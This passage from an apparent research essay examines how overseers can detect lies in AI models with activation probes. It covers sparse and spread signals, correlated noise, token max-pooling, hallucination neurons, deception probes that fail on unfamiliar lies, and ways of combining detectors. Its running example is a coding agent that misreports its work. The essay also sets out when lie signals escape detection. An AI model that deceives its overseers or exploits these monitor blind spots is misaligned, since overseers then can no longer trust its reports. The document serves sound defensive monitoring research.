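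Some signals are too weak for any method that doesn't know where to look. Suppose *n*^(1−β) of the *n* units shift by √(2*r* log *n*), with β between ½ and 1. Building on earlier work by Ingster, Donoho and Jin give the value that *r* has to exceed for detection to be possible as *n* grows:

- β − ½, if β is at most ¾;
- (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is larger.

Higher criticism can detect shifts above this boundary without requiring the number of shifted units or the size of the shift as inputs. Below the boundary, even a test designed for that exact number and size ends up no better than guessing.

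For four units out of 10,000, β is about 0.85 and the boundary is at a shift of about 2.6. A lie that shifts four units by 2 would therefore probably escape every general test, while a probe aimed at those four units would score 4 and catch about 95% of such lies. (The theory describes very large *n*, and Donoho and Jin warn that signals just above the boundary can require enormous numbers of units.)

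### What real networks do to the arithmetic

Units in a real network aren't independent, which can make spread signals much harder to detect. Suppose every pair of the 10,000 units has a correlation of 0.01. The noise no longer cancels when a probe averages over all the units, so the variance of the spread probe's score rises from 1 to about 101, and its average score of 12 is only 1.2 standard deviations. The probe on four units barely changes, because its variance rises only to 1.03. Under these conditions, the concentrated lie is much easier to catch than the spread one for someone who knows which units carry it.

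Correlation can even make concentrated signals easier to detect. If two units each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and a lie shifts one of them by 1, their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so the shift is 2.2 standard deviations instead of 1. Hall and Jin (2010), in *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise*, found that independent noise is the hardest case for a detector that uses the correlations well. Standard higher criticism ignores them and does poorly. However, most of their results assume the correlations are known. An overseer with 10,000 units would have to estimate nearly 50 million correlations from honest reports, and these might change when the agent moves to a different kind of work.

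Later layers also mix signals. A neuron writes its output into the residual stream as a pattern over many numbers, and nothing encourages features to line up with single numbers there. If the mixing works like a rotation, it preserves the total length of a shift but not its concentration. A shift of 6 in each of four neurons could become roughly 0.12 in each of 10,000 numbers. The two lies in the example could then be the same lie measured in two places, and the test on the largest unit would catch it at the neurons but miss it in the stream.

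A signal can also be concentrated in a few words. If a probe's score rises by 4 on five tokens of a 500-token report, the average over the report rises by only 0.04. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found this problem at Google DeepMind in probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes that instead used the highest-scoring token for each of several learned patterns did better on long inputs than probes that average. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, study factual errors and explain mathematically why the maximum can work better. If only *s* of a response's *T* tokens carry any evidence, averaging shrinks the training signal by a factor of roughly *T*/*s*, while taking the maximum preserves it.

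### A few neurons that predict

Whether concentrated signals occur in language models at all is a separate question. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, an early systematic search, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for more than 100 features in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They used *sparse probes*, which can read only a fixed number of neurons, sometimes just one.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" reports single neurons in the middle layers that seemed to respond only to French text or to code in the programming language Go. Ablating a French neuron raised the loss on French by 8% in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in the largest. In the early layers, three neurons together picked out the phrase "social security" almost perfectly, but each also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. A test on the most active neuron would be nearly useless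 there, because many unrelated phrases could have caused the high activation.

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used sparse probes to find neurons that predict hallucination, which is plausible but false output rather than deliberate deception. (This is a different team from the one that trained weight-sparse transformers.) In six models, fewer than 0.1% of the neurons were enough. In a model with 27 billion parameters, a classifier using these neurons correctly classified 83.6% of trivia answers, compared with 65.2% for one using the same number of random neurons.

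However, a sparse probe can make a signal look more concentrated than it is. If ten neurons carry nearly the same information, a probe penalized for each neuron it uses will select one or two of them, more or less arbitrarily. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in a 4-billion-parameter model in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. Detection worked again, but 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the probe had left out. When they switched to a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained among the top neurons.

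Suppressing nine selected neurons lowered the model's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The selected neurons therefore have a small effect beyond that of random ones. A team that found ten such neurons for lying could use them as a monitor, but other neurons may also carry information about the lie.

### Sparse features and unfamiliar lies

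In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) studied how the type of lie, the depth of the layer and "sparsity" affect deception probes. By sparsity they mean using features from a sparse autoencoder in place of ordinary activations. They didn't vary how many units carry the signal, so the study doesn't directly test the effect of concentration. Probes did about equally well on both versions of the activations in Google's Gemma 2 27B, so rewriting activations as sparse features didn't make lies easier to detect.

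Their other results are more useful here because they show what happens when a probe points the wrong way. They trained probes on fabrications and tested them on other kinds of lies in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. In one test set, the model falsely denies knowing how to do something hazardous. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.14 on this set at an early layer and 0.13 at a deeper one, which means it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

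A probe trained on part of the same test set scored about 0.95, but it read activations from a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. The fairest comparison is with a probe that read the same follow-up activations but was trained on the fabrications. At the deeper layer, that probe scored 0.12. The activations therefore contained the signal, and the training data accounted for nearly all of the difference in scores. Moustafa and colleagues think the mismatch between their synthetic training lies and the test prompts probably contributed.

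Depth had no consistent effect either. Moving to the deeper layer raised the linear probe's score from 0.76 to 0.84 when the model was pretending to be something it wasn't, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 when the model gave wrong answers to questions in a harmful context. In a separate comparison of training sets, the one that combined fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was never the best. An overseer may therefore do better with several specialized probes than with one broad one.

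### A small head with effects further on

A unit can also strongly affect a model's behavior while contributing little to the output directly. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, measured which attention heads help a model get from recognizing a sensitive request to refusing it. The measurements concern refusal rather than deception, but they are relevant to any search for a small part of a model that causes a behavior.

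In Qwen3-8B, one head in layer 17 accounted for less than 1% of the direct effect on the output. Among the model's 1,152 heads, it ranked 149th by this measure on 24 pairs of prompts and 292nd on 120 pairs. Frank swapped the head's activations between sensitive prompts and matched ordinary ones. Putting the ordinary activation into the sensitive prompt closed 1.13% of the measured gap between the two kinds of prompt, and the reverse swap had an effect of 0.34%. Both effects were small, but the combined result was about 70 times the average from randomized data. Switching the head off also weakened the direct contributions of five of the six later heads Frank tested.

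Ablating a single head hardly changed what a model wrote. Phi-4-mini, where Frank found a head with a similar role, refused all 33 requests before the ablation and 32 afterwards. After ten heads across several layers were ablated, it refused 8. An earlier abstract of *How Alignment Routes* reports that ablating heads one at a time had up to 58 times less effect in a model with 72 billion parameters. It also reports that this method missed heads that swapping had identified.

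An auditor who ablated heads one by one and watched the replies could easily have dismissed the head in layer 17, and self-repair makes this mistake more likely. Swapping may also have missed relevant heads, since Frank tried it on only ten heads in Qwen3-8B, chosen by earlier screening.

If lying works in a similar way, a small trigger in the middle of the network could set off a much broader signal in later layers. A broad detector would then have a good chance of catching the lie, even though the trigger itself contributes almost nothing to what the detector measures. Deleting the trigger would be harder than detecting the lie.

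### Which detectors to combine

When overseers know where the signal should be, they can train a probe on that region's activations to detect the kinds of lie they have examples of, and test the region's largest activation to detect unfamiliar kinds. Searching fewer units makes this second test more sensitive, because the largest of 100 honest activations is usually smaller than the largest of 10,000. If a lie shifts four units by 4 each, a test on the largest of 10,000 activations catches about 56% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. The same test on a region of 100 units that includes those four catches about 96%. Overseers should still reserve part of their false-alarm allowance for testing the rest of the network, in case the signal is outside the region.

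Someone who doesn't know where the signal is can combine tests. *Asymptotic Independence of the Quadratic form and Maximum of Independent Random Variables* (2022) recommends using a sum and a maximum together, because the sum works well only for spread signals and the maximum only for concentrated ones. In large samples the two results are nearly independent, which makes them easy to combine. The combined test loses some power when the signal is spread out. According to *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2022), it then has about as much power as the sum test run at half the false-alarm rate. In the worked example, it would catch about 6% of the spread lies instead of 10%, and still catch nearly all of the concentrated ones. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), a review, describes versions that don't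 need the noise to follow a normal distribution.

The combined test still catches few of the lies whose signal is spread out, so overseers would also want several probes, each trained on a different type of lie and applied at more than one layer. Each extra probe adds false alarms, so the thresholds have to rise.

Another weakness of general tests is that they detect anything unusual, so an honest report about a rare programming language might set them off as readily as a lie. An alarm should therefore lead to a second check before anyone treats the report as deceptive. Kramár and colleagues found that a two-stage check worked well for cyberattack requests. Their probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8% of inputs to a language model. Together they made fewer errors than either alone, although the error bars were wide. For the coding agent, the second check could compare the report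 with the test log, which would work wherever in the network the lie came from.
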